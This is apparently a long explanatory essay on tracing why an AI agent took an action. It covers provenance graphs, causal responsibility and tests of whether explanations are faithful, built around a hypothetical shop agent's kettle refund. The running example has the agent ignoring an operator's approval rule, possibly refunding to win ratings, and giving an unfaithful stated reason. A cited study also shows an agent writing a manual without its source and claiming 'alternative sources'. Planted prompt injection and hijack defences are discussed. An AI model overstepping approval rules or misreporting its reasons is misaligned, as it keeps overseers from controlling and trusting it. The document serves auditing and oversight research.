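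This version of the account is simpler than Halpern and Pearl's because the derivations of a query result have no order in time. Both derivations of order 201, for example, hold at once. In *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009) show that Bob's throw can be a cause in one model of a rock-throwing story and not in another, although the bottle breaks under the same conditions in both. The difference is whether the model includes the fact that Alice's rock hit first. An agent's run does have an order of events, so if the ratings note and the policy page would each have been enough to produce the kettle refund, counting derivations might not settle which one caused it.

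The definition of a cause is still disputed. Halpern's 2015 version no longer allows imaginary changes to other events, which can only be held at their actual values. For order 201, this would rule out deleting u to test t, so rows t and u together would be a cause and t alone would be part of one. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove one definition right and suggests judging them by their usefulness. The choice makes little difference here to someone repairing a database, who should look at both rows under either version.

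### How much work the answers take

Meliou and colleagues proved that, for ordinary queries that filter and join tables, another database query can find the actual causes in time that grows polynomially with the size of the database. For arbitrary logical formulas, the same problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the input grows.

Responsibility is harder to compute because it requires finding the smallest contingency set among what may be a huge number. For queries that use each table only once, the difficulty depends on how the tables connect. If they form a chain, as complaints and policies do, the problem is like finding the fewest pipes to cut to stop water flowing through a network, and fast algorithms exist. If three tables form a ring, with each linked to the other two, the problem is NP-hard. For missing rows, computing responsibility is always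 manageable, because a query over m tables never needs a contingency set of more than m − 1 rows.

In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) found that the original classification of queries had labeled some hard ones as easy, and corrected it. They also studied a simpler measure, resilience, which is the smallest number of deletions that would remove a result. It is 1 for order 202 and 2 for order 201. Resilience is easy to compute for more queries than responsibility is, but it does not rank the individual rows.

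Rules that refer to each other through "not" are harder still. In *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, Thapa (2026) describes a policy that approves eligible applications unless something blocks them. High risk blocks an application unless it has been cleared, and an audit clears it unless it is blocked. For a high-risk application with an audit, whether it is blocked depends on whether it is cleared, and vice versa, so the rules leave its approval undefined. Adding a clearance certificate gets the application approved. Deleting the certificate makes the approval undefined again, so the certificate's responsibility for that change is 1. Turning the approval into a refusal requires deleting the audit first, so the certificate's responsibility for that change is only 1/2. The same fact can therefore have different responsibility scores depending on which alternative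 the questioner has in mind. Thapa proved that deciding whether a contingency set of a given size exists is NP-complete for such programs, even for one with a single rule.

### A query with an exact meaning

All of this theory depends on the query having an exactly defined meaning, much as the Whyline depended on deterministic code that it could analyse. Halpern and Pearl's account requires a model of how each event depends on the others, and they stress that every causal claim is relative to the chosen model. Chockler and Halpern assume that the model is known, and for a database, the query supplies it. If an employee read the two tables and decided on refunds by judgement, we would still have the tables and the decisions, but we could not write down the expression tx + uy.

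Provenance can be an accurate record of a query that does not express the user's question. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) applies how-provenance to questions about facts taken from text. In all 311 cases where the software recovered a derivation, the derivation matched what the query had done. One question was about when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the correct year, 1986, but never established that the company had published the game.

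When a language model processes the data directly, there may be no exact query to record. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) defines true provenance as that which lets a person reach the same answer as the model, and finds that for some tasks none exists. For other tasks, the software can return the wrong provenance even though the model's answer is right.

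## Building a provenance graph from an agent's run

An agent's log lists events in the order they happened, without a query like the one behind a database result to show how each item was used. Two neighbouring steps may be unrelated, and a step may use a value from fifty steps earlier. To turn the log into a graph, someone has to decide what the nodes are and what justifies a link between them.

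### A vocabulary for nodes and links

Many systems use vocabulary from PROV, the provenance standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility and can be a person, a company or software. In the kettle refund, the order lookup is an activity that used the number 118 and generated the order record.

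PROV also has a link for derivation, which is harder to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter's work used that paint and generated a picture, but we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and the standard deliberately leaves open how to determine whether there was any. This is the main difficulty for an AI agent. The ratings note was available when the agent chose to refund the kettle, but it may not have influenced that choice.

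*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It represents each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, and it links each tool call to the model calls that informed it. The software records this automatically once a programmer adds a line above each tool's code and a wrapper around the model. The researchers demonstrated it on a mock version of a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent helps control a metal 3D printer. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several options, another program scores them, and GPT-4o picks one.

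One query traces a decision back through the scores and predictions to the sensor readings. Because the agent takes the previous layer's decision into account, the query also returns that decision and, through it, all the earlier ones. Another query retrieves the model's response explaining a decision. This response is the model's stated reason, and storing it in a graph makes it easier to find but no more accurate.

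### Influence and justification

In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues survey 71 works on agent records and distinguish execution provenance from evidence tracing, which provenance graphs often mix. Execution provenance covers the whole run, including what each step used, produced and caused. Evidence tracing covers whether one piece of content supports, contradicts or derives from another. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

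In the kettle refund, anyone who reads the policy page can judge that it supports the claim "policy allows a refund", without knowing anything about the run. They can also see that the ratings note gives this customer no right to a refund, but the note could still be the reason the agent paid. An auditor who looked only at the evidence would see a well-supported refund and might never ask about the note.

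The survey defines nine types of link, including two that are especially easy to confuse. A step *uses* an item if the harness supplied it, and *depends on* an item if the step would have gone differently without it. For example, a step can use ten passages and depend on only one. The harness can log every use, but extra logging can't reveal a dependency, because that requires a test such as replay. Wang and colleagues therefore advise anyone building an auditable agent to keep the log at the level of steps and spend the money on replay and people who judge the evidence.

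They also sort links by origin. Instrumented links come from the harness, declared links from the agent's own reports, and inferred links from someone or something that examined the run afterwards.

The survey identifies three gaps in the field. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses for it, such as debugging and safety checks. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence and memory to actions and repairs. Hardly any systems are reported to protect their records against tampering. These findings apply only to the works the survey covers, which were found by following citations from fifteen starting points and classified without an independent second coder. Such benchmarks are lacking partly because a run can have several defensible graphs. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether a passage counts as a dependency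 if it was present but unnecessary.

### The graph of the kettle refund

A precise notation for these graphs comes from Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, a system that blocks hijacked actions. They write a run as the user's prompt u followed by tool calls:

τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ = (tᵢ, Aᵢ, rᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the name of the tool, Aᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result. Each argument has a name, a value, a set of sources drawn from u and the earlier calls, and a derivation type. The type is "verbatim" for a copied value, "derived" for a transformed one and "generated" for one the model made up. For the refund, the arguments are:

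| Argument | Value | Sources | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | 118 | Customer's message, order lookup | Verbatim |
| Amount | $80 | Order lookup | Verbatim |

This explains both values but not why the agent chose to issue a refund, because the notation attaches sources to each argument and none to tᵢ, the choice of tool. To include that choice, we have to add the model call that produced it. In the drawing below, double lines show copied values and single lines show everything else the log records.

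```
customer's message ==118==> order lookup ---> order record
order record ==118, $80==> refund ---> confirmation

operator's instructions ---+
customer's message      ---+
order record            ---+---> model call ---> refund
ratings note            ---+
policy page             ---+
```

The double lines run from the refund to the order record and end at the customer's message. The ratings note has only a single line because none of its words reappear in the refund. The single line means that the note was in the context. The operator's instructions, including the approval rule that the agent ignored, have the same kind of line.

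The missing sources also matter for security. A planted sentence such as "refund all late orders" could produce the kettle refund with both arguments copied from the shop's own records. Sequeira and colleagues argue that a hijacked action always takes at least one argument from an untrusted source, such as an incoming email, but that is true only in cases like an attacker wanting money sent to a new account.

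### Why the backward slice contains everything

Following the links backwards works well until it reaches the model call, which has a link from every item in its context. In the five-line refund program, the slice could leave out line 2 because line 4 had overwritten its value. Text in a context stays available to the model until the harness removes it, so none of it can be left out for a similar reason. A complete backward slice of the kettle refund includes the instructions, the customer's message, the order record, the note, the policy page and the descriptions of tools that the agent never called. It excludes only text that arrived later or never reached the model.

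Security researchers have the same problem when they attach labels such as "private" or "untrusted" to data and track where the data goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that when a model combines several sources, we currently have to assume its output carries all of their labels. Soon every item has every label, so the labels can't be used to tell items apart.

An agent's run only partly meets the four conditions that the Whyline's answers depend on. Its dependencies are discrete and recorded between tools but not inside a model call, and the run is not deterministic. The harness contains some readable rules, such as one that retries a failed call, but the refund decision did not come from one. The menu of questions carries over best, because software could offer "why did the agent call this tool?" and "why didn't it?" for each tool on a list. But an agent whose only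 tool is a shell can do almost anything with it, and a menu of tool names would not include "why did the agent trust an outdated page?"

### Thinning the graph

To be useful, a graph needs fewer links, and the methods for choosing them give different results for the kettle refund.

| Method | What it would link to the refund | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching copied values | The order record | Misses influence that leaves no copied text |
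| Labels that follow data | Everything in the context | Includes text that made no difference |
| Sources the agent declares | Probably the policy page | The agent may name a source that played no part |
| Links another model infers | Probably the policy page | The link may only look sensible |

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, start with copied values. Their prototype rebuilds a graph from an ordinary log after the run. It collects identifying strings from each result, such as file names and web addresses, and draws a link from result eⱼ to a later call cᵢ if

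K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

where K(eⱼ) is the set of strings that identify the result and refs(cᵢ) is the set of references in the call's arguments. In words, the later call has to mention something that identifies the earlier result.

Short strings can match by chance, since "80" might be a price in one place and a percentage in another. To avoid this, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, accept only web addresses, full file paths, file names, hashes and unique identifiers, and only when the match is unique. That rule would remove even the links for "118" and "$80". They say the remaining links record "lexical reuse rather than semantic causality".

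Graphs of this kind can still help people find things in a long history. The same paper reports a test of how often a search method could retrieve all the evidence for a question within 2,048 tokens. Using the graph raised the success rate by 4.55 percentage points across 2,000 questions, and by 11.83 points for questions that needed several separate facts. It made no detectable difference for questions about a single fact. The test did not examine whether the retrieved material had caused anything.

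*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called FIDES, describes a basic design in which each response takes on the labels of every message and tool description the model received. This doesn't miss any influence from the context, but the paper acknowledges that it may be overly conservative, since a response can carry labels from messages that didn't affect it.

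The paper also describes a narrower method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The omitted messages can influence the new response only by affecting which messages the method selects. This gives a smaller and more reliable set of links if the agent acts on the new response. If the shop used the method after the refund had gone out, it would learn about the new response, not the one that led to the payment.

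Another approach, used by Sequeira and colleagues, is to ask the agent for the sources recorded in their notation. Their software adds instructions to the prompt and extra fields to each tool, the agent fills in the fields, and the software removes them before the tool runs. They do not fully trust these reports, so they also search untrusted results for each value. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the number appears in an email, the search reveals the discrepancy. The search works only for copied values. It could not check an agent's claim that it chose a refund because of the policy page, because there would be no string to search for.

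A second model can also propose links. After matching strings, AgentTrails looks for looser similarities and uses a language model to refine the graph. It accepts the model's edits only if they refer to real nodes and respect the order of events, and it keeps them distinct from exact matches. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model call to check whether a proposed output reveals protected records, which can catch a paraphrase that string matching would miss. This is a reasonable job for a model because it can compare the two texts, but it can't find out why an agent chose a refund by making such a comparison.

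Links that the agent declares or another model infers are stated reasons in another form. When the agent enters "policy page" in a source field, it is making the same claim as in its step 4 sentence. The second model did not make the choice, so it can only infer a plausible link from the log, which includes that sentence. Both models could name the policy page even if the ratings note led to the refund, and the graph would then seem to confirm the agent's explanation when it only repeats it.

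The categories in Wang and colleagues' survey can hide this problem. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest kind, but its "inferred" category includes both links based on a model's opinion and those based on the result of a replay. Readers need to know which kind a link is, because only a replay tests it.

### Comparing several runs

The graph of one run can't show whether the note made a difference, but graphs of many runs might provide a clue. The difficulty is lining them up, since an agent may do the same job in a different order, repeat calls or skip some. AgentTrails summarises each tool call by features such as the tool's name, the form of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original inputs it traces back to. It then scores the similarity of two calls as

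S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. Similar calls from different runs become a single node, which keeps a list of the runs it came from.

Wu and colleagues used this to compare three analyses of genetic data. The highest-scoring run loaded two datasets, filtered and joined them, and went directly to the final analysis. The other two included extra calls off that path. The shop could merge its runs on late orders in the same way and see whether refunds occur mostly in runs where the agent read the ratings note.

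If they did, the shop would have a good reason to test the note, but the pattern could have another cause. Perhaps the agent checks its memory mainly when a customer is angry, and would refund angry customers anyway. The graphs could also be wrong. The prototype's developers have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten runs, but they describe the results only as promising and have not finished the evaluation.

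### Letting ordinary code carry the data

Some designs make part of the graph exact by limiting what the model reads. FIDES can hide a tool's result in a variable. The model can then have the harness pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. As long as the contents stay hidden, they can't influence the model's choice.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, works out the expected steps and data flows from the user's request. It divides the work between two models, and the "quarantined" one reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. *SPA* (2026) also plans first, and gives explicit rules for the labels. A step's output takes the labels of all its inputs and of any conditions that led to the step.

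Suppose that the shop's agent had written a plan like this before it read anything except the instructions and the customer's message:

```
1  order = look_up_order(118)
2  note = read_memory()
3  page = search_policies("late orders")
4  allowed = ask_model("Does this page allow a refund?", page, order)
5  if allowed:
6      refund(order.number, order.price)
```

Ordinary slicing works here. Line 6 uses the order from line 1 and runs only if the test on line 5 succeeds. The test uses the answer from line 4, which uses the order and the policy page. Line 2 ran, but nothing used the note, so the note did not lead to the refund. We can conclude this without relying on anyone's account of the run.

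The graph is still inexact inside line 4, because it doesn't show how the model interpreted the page or whether the six-day delay mattered. But an investigator now has only two texts and a question to examine, instead of the whole context. The plan also needs explaining, because a model wrote it. The customer asked only where the order was, so a plan based on that message would probably not have included a refund.

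This clarity makes the agent less flexible. Sequeira and colleagues criticise CaMeL for high overhead and cite a benchmark called AgentDyn, on which it completed none of the open-ended tasks. They are promoting a competing system, but fixing the steps in advance does limit how an agent can respond to what it finds. A fixed plan prevents actions like the kettle refund, which the agent decided on halfway through.

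### When the record is incomplete

Compaction makes the slice harder to thin. In a graph, it is an activity that uses the whole earlier context and generates a summary. Every later step uses that summary, so as far as the graph shows, it may depend on everything that came before. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* applies the same rule to stored summaries, giving each one the labels of all the records it draws on. Even if a summary leaves out the ratings note, the note may have affected how the model described the refund policy. If the harness did not save the original text, the graph goes back no further than the summary.

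Memory creates a similar gap between runs, since the graph can't show where the ratings note came from unless the memory store saved a reference to the run that wrote it. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each note's source, the time of writing, the operation that produced it and its later revisions. The memory systems they reviewed all keep some record of writing and retrieval, but none fully handles conflicting notes or checks notes against evidence. Security tools that monitor memory from outside do better on both, but their findings are lost when the session ends. Even complete records might not give a simple answer, because a note that "past refunds earned five-star ratings" may generalise from dozens of runs, and its lineage would include all of them.

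When several agents share a task, each has its own context, and the messages between them become links in the graph. Dividing the work can make the slice smaller, since an agent can depend only on what reaches it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread in such groups during tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using language models. Once a simulated agent received sensitive data, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive.

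Labels spread less when more agents shared the work and when agents could contact each other directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points compared with direct contact. No arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation was about security, but a backward slice that treats every message as a possible influence would grow in the same way.

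The log may also lack the outcome of an action. If the system crashes after it sends the refund but before the confirmation arrives, the log shows a request with no result. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that marks such an outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically try again. "Unknown" is the right record, since the customer may already have the $80.

Finally, someone may change the log. Zhang's software keeps its evidence separate from the agent's permissions, but an administrator with direct access to the database can still alter it. That matters most when the company that runs the agent also supplies the log to an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could commit to the graph's structure, meaning its nodes, links and order, so that an auditor could detect deletions without seeing customers' data. This would show that nobody had removed the link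 between the policy page and the refund since the company made the commitment, but not that the page had led to the refund.

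## What makes an explanation of an action faithful

Suppose the shop asks its agent why it refunded the kettle, and the agent answers that the order was late and the policy allows refunds on late orders. Most people would accept that, so the answer is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. If the ratings note led to the refund, and the delay and the policy page made no difference, the agent's answer is not faithful.

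A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8 percent probability that the text leaves this open. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave a 93.8 percent probability that the man is outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outside. A faithful explanation would have to mention the word "greyish", but few readers would believe that explanation.

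Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on it to decide whether to trust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

### Three meanings of "because"

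"The agent paid because of the policy page" could mean that the page was available to the agent, that it influenced the agent, or that it supported the payment. An item is available if it is in the context when the agent chooses the action. It has influence if it changes how likely the action is. It gives support if it is a good reason for the action. Each can hold without the other two:

| Item | Available | Influenced the refund | Supported the refund |
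|---|---|---|---|
| The description of a gift-wrapping tool that made no difference | Yes | No | No |
| The ratings note, if a compaction dropped it after it had affected the wording of the summary | No | Yes | No |
| A current rule allowing the refund, on a page the agent never opened | No | No | Yes |

Philosophers similarly distinguish reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to impose it but not her reason for doing so. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Donald Davidson's general version of the point, that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason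 not be the reason why he did it".

The same gap appears when a model cites its sources. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, and the reader can't tell from the citation whether the model used the document.

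Requiring support makes sense for citations, because people use them to check facts, but the same requirement would exclude some of the explanations of actions that overseers most need. An example is an agent's true admission that it paid a refund because past refunds had earned five-star ratings.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. The model in the study correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven moved like this. The experiment doesn't show whether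 the answer came from the Ledger article or the model's training.

### Comparing influence with mention

One way to test an explanation is to insert a factor into the input and, if the model's answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) illustrates this with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful". Adding that Jordan *secretly* stayed late might change the answer to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

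For each insertion, the experimenter records two values:

- I = 1 if the decision changes, and 0 if it doesn't
- M = 1 if the explanation given after the insertion names the factor, and 0 if it doesn't

Siegel and colleagues' measure, the Phi-CCT, is the correlation between I and M over many cases. It is 1 if the explanations name the factor exactly when it changed the decision, and 0 if whether they name the factor is unrelated to whether it changed the decision.

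Suppose the shop takes 100 contexts from cases about late orders, adds the ratings note to each, and gets these invented results:

| | Explanation names the note | Explanation doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | a = 16 | b = 4 |
| Decision didn't change | c = 4 | d = 76 |

For a table like this, the correlation is

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which gives (16 · 76 − 4 · 4) / √(20 · 80 · 20 · 80) = 1200 / 1600 = 0.75.

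An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues used only the top row, where this agent names the note in 16 of 20 cases, or 80 percent. An agent that named the note 90 percent of the time, whether or not the note had an effect, would score higher on that test, with 18 of 20. Its bottom row would be 72 and 8, so 18 · 8 − 2 · 72 = 0 and its Phi-CCT would be zero.

The Phi-CCT can be low when influential factors are rare, even if the agent usually names them. If the note changed 1 percent of decisions instead of 20, and the agent still named it at the same rate in each row (80 and 5 percent), the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.32. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed a large model's decision, and the model scored higher when they asked it for concise explanations, which mention fewer irrelevant words. They therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC,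 which keeps the mention rates for the two rows separate and compares them across explanations of different lengths.

Redundant reasons are a bigger problem. If the policy page was already enough to produce a refund, adding the ratings note doesn't change the outcome, so I is 0 even if the agent relied on both. An agent that truthfully named the note as a reason would lose points. The but-for test failed in the same way for order 201, which qualified for a refund on two separate grounds.

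Deciding whether an explanation names a factor is also hard. Siegel and colleagues search for the inserted word, so "the ratings note was irrelevant" would count as a mention, and "customers liked it last time" would not. Finally, the score describes a whole set of explanations, so it can make the agent's account of order 118 more credible but can't confirm it.

### Testing whether an explanation helps prediction

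Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They show a second model, the predictor, what the first model decided on one input, and ask what it will decide on a slightly different one. The predictor answers once without the first model's explanation and once with it. They then run the first model on the altered input to see which predictions were right. Their measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

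NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations remove 30 percent of its errors. A negative score means that the explanations lowered the predictor's accuracy.

In one case from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

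This method tests the explanation as a whole and doesn't depend on matching words. The altered inputs in the main experiment also came from real datasets, such as patient records, and could differ in two features at once, which makes them more natural than sentences with a random adjective added. But the score depends on which altered inputs and predictors the experimenter chooses. It is also an average, so it can hide badly misleading individual explanations.

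A more basic problem is that an explanation can improve predictions without naming the cause. Suppose the support agent gives refunds because of its ratings note, which it reads mainly when a customer is angry. "I refund angry customers" would then predict its behaviour quite well. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written by outside models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, these achieved an NSG of 31.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the models' own explanations. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that outside models lack, but most of the gain was available without that information.

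### When the same context leads to different actions

Siegel and colleagues turned off random sampling so that a changed decision would reflect the inserted word and not chance. Agents usually run with sampling on. Suppose the support agent issues a refund in 70 of 100 replays with the ratings note and 20 of 100 without it. The note then explains why a refund was likely, but it may not explain the refund on order 118, because the agent might have issued that one without the note.

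If those rates are accurate, the shop can still put a limit on this possibility. Removing the note from all 100 runs, while keeping everything else the same, including chance, would leave 20 refunds. So at least 50 of the 70 refunds, or 71 percent, depended on the note.

Finding out whether this particular refund did requires repeating the run with the same luck. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure, which adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. An operator who saves the random numbers can reuse them after editing the context. Here is a simplified case in which the agent chooses between "refund" and "reply":

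| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| "Reply" | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

With the note removed and the same random draws, the agent sends a reply instead of issuing the refund, so this refund depended on the note. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this question, about what one particular text would have been, from the more common question of how an intervention changes a model's output in general.

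The answer depends on the sampling procedure, because two procedures could give every token the same probability but choose different tokens after the edit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) favours the Gumbel procedure partly because it keeps the original token unless that token has become less likely relative to others. That seems sensible, but if the agent sampled some other way, the result depends on an assumption about how the random draws would have turned out.

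Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well any explanation can predict them. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, because the model sometimes gives a different answer. Qwen3-32B's explanations reached 35.6 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100 percent.

Which question matters depends on the shop's goal. To reduce future refunds, it needs to know what makes them likely. In a dispute over who should cover one $80 payment, it may need to know what produced that payment.

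### Causes in training and different levels of explanation

Some causes are not in the context at all. Cheah and colleagues write the decision Y and the explanation Z as

Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

where X is the prompt and each U stands for hidden factors, such as training data, the model's general tendencies and sampling noise. These factors can affect the explanation directly, so the model can produce a convincing justification that has little to do with how it decided.

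If the cause is a trained tendency to please customers, the shop could delete the note and the policy page and learn that neither was necessary, but it wouldn't learn what in training was responsible. Naming such a cause can't improve an explanation's score on the Phi-CCT, because the Phi-CCT tests only factors that someone inserts into the input. It can improve the score on the predictive test, since "I refund almost anyone who mentions a delay" would help a reader predict what the agent does, even though it cites no text.

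Explanations at different levels can all be true. The ratings note may have raised the chance of a refund, certain activations may have carried the note's content to the choice of action, and training may be why the model responds to ratings. The shop can act on the first explanation by deleting the note, while the model's developer would need the others. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how models generate citations internally, because even a correct citation may not identify what caused a model to make the statement.

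Looking inside the model can also show that an explanation in terms of the text was wrong. Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, the ratings note might lead to a refund only because the extra text weakens the effect of the approval rule. Deleting the note would prevent the refund, but the explanation "because refunds earn five stars" would still be false. The shop could test for this by replacing the note with an unrelated one of the same length.

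An agent's reasoning text is both a step in its run and an account of that run, so it can be faithful in two senses. Siegel and colleagues call it causally faithful if the decision depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. Suppose the ratings note led the agent to write "the order is late and policy allows a refund", and that sentence led it to issue the refund. The sentence is causally faithful, since deleting it would prevent the refund, but it leaves out the note's role in the decision.

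### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for the explanations language models give of themselves. According to the paper, the tests rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in older work, including that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of an input contributes independently. But language models can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change a decision. They may also ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. Some still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Unnatural edits can cause other problems, such as a refusal to answer.

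Much of this is an argument for better experiments. Repeated runs can separate the effect of an edit from chance if the experimenter also runs the unedited version. Without that comparison, results can mislead. In one part of Khan and Bhuyan's study, the model cited a doctored passage in 79 to 90 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because they had chosen passages that the model was already citing, so the rate before the edit was 100 percent.

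Sensitivity to a comma doesn't invalidate a test either. If the comma changed the decision, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. As for reliance on training, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if an explanation credits certain words and the decision stays the same when those words are removed, the test may have correctly shown that the explanation is unfaithful.

Researchers can also design tests for self-explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for an edit to the input that would reverse its decision, then makes the edit and checks whether the decision changes. The edit should be small, since rewriting the whole input could reverse almost any decision. The support agent might say that it wouldn't have refunded an order that arrived on time, and the shop could test this by running the agent again with the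 delivery date changed.

The assumption that items act independently is harder to fix. Changing one item at a time misses causes that are redundant or that work only in combination, and a context with 20 items has more than a million possible combinations to test.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected problems like these. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues want to put more weight on whether explanations help people act, but they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For the shop, an explanation that leaves out some minor influences may still be faithful enough if it correctly identifies which repair would work.

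## Measuring influence by changing the record and running the agent again

The shop can measure the influence of the ratings note in two ways. It can keep the refund fixed and calculate how probable it was under different versions of the context. It can also use replay, which takes many more runs of the agent.

### Scoring the action without a new run

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so anyone who runs the model can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular text after a particular context. Qian and colleagues use these probabilities in a method they call agentic attribution. They divide the trajectory into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action. They give the model only the first component and calculate the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took. Then they add the second component and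 calculate it again, and continue until they have revealed everything that came before the action. A component's score is the gain when it first appears:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Suppose the chance of the kettle refund is 10 percent when the context contains only the instructions, the customer's message and the order record. It rises to 80 percent when the ratings note appears, then to 90 percent when the policy page appears. With natural logarithms, the gain is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 for the note and log(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 for the page.

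Qian and colleagues then look for the sentences responsible within each high-scoring component. They calculate two numbers for a sentence s, where "context" means everything up to and including its component:

Drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context)

Drop is large if removing the sentence makes the action much less likely. Hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action about as likely as the whole context does. The sentence's score is the sum of the two, in which the probability under the full context cancels out:

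Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context without s)

The score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps when reasons are redundant, because a sentence that would be enough by itself ranks above an irrelevant one even if removing either changes nothing.

The researchers tried the method on eight trajectories generated with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest gain came from an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had been worth the money. In another, an agent couldn't find the report it was supposed to base a training manual on, but wrote the manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The user's request scored highest, which suggests that the agent built the manual from details in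 the request.

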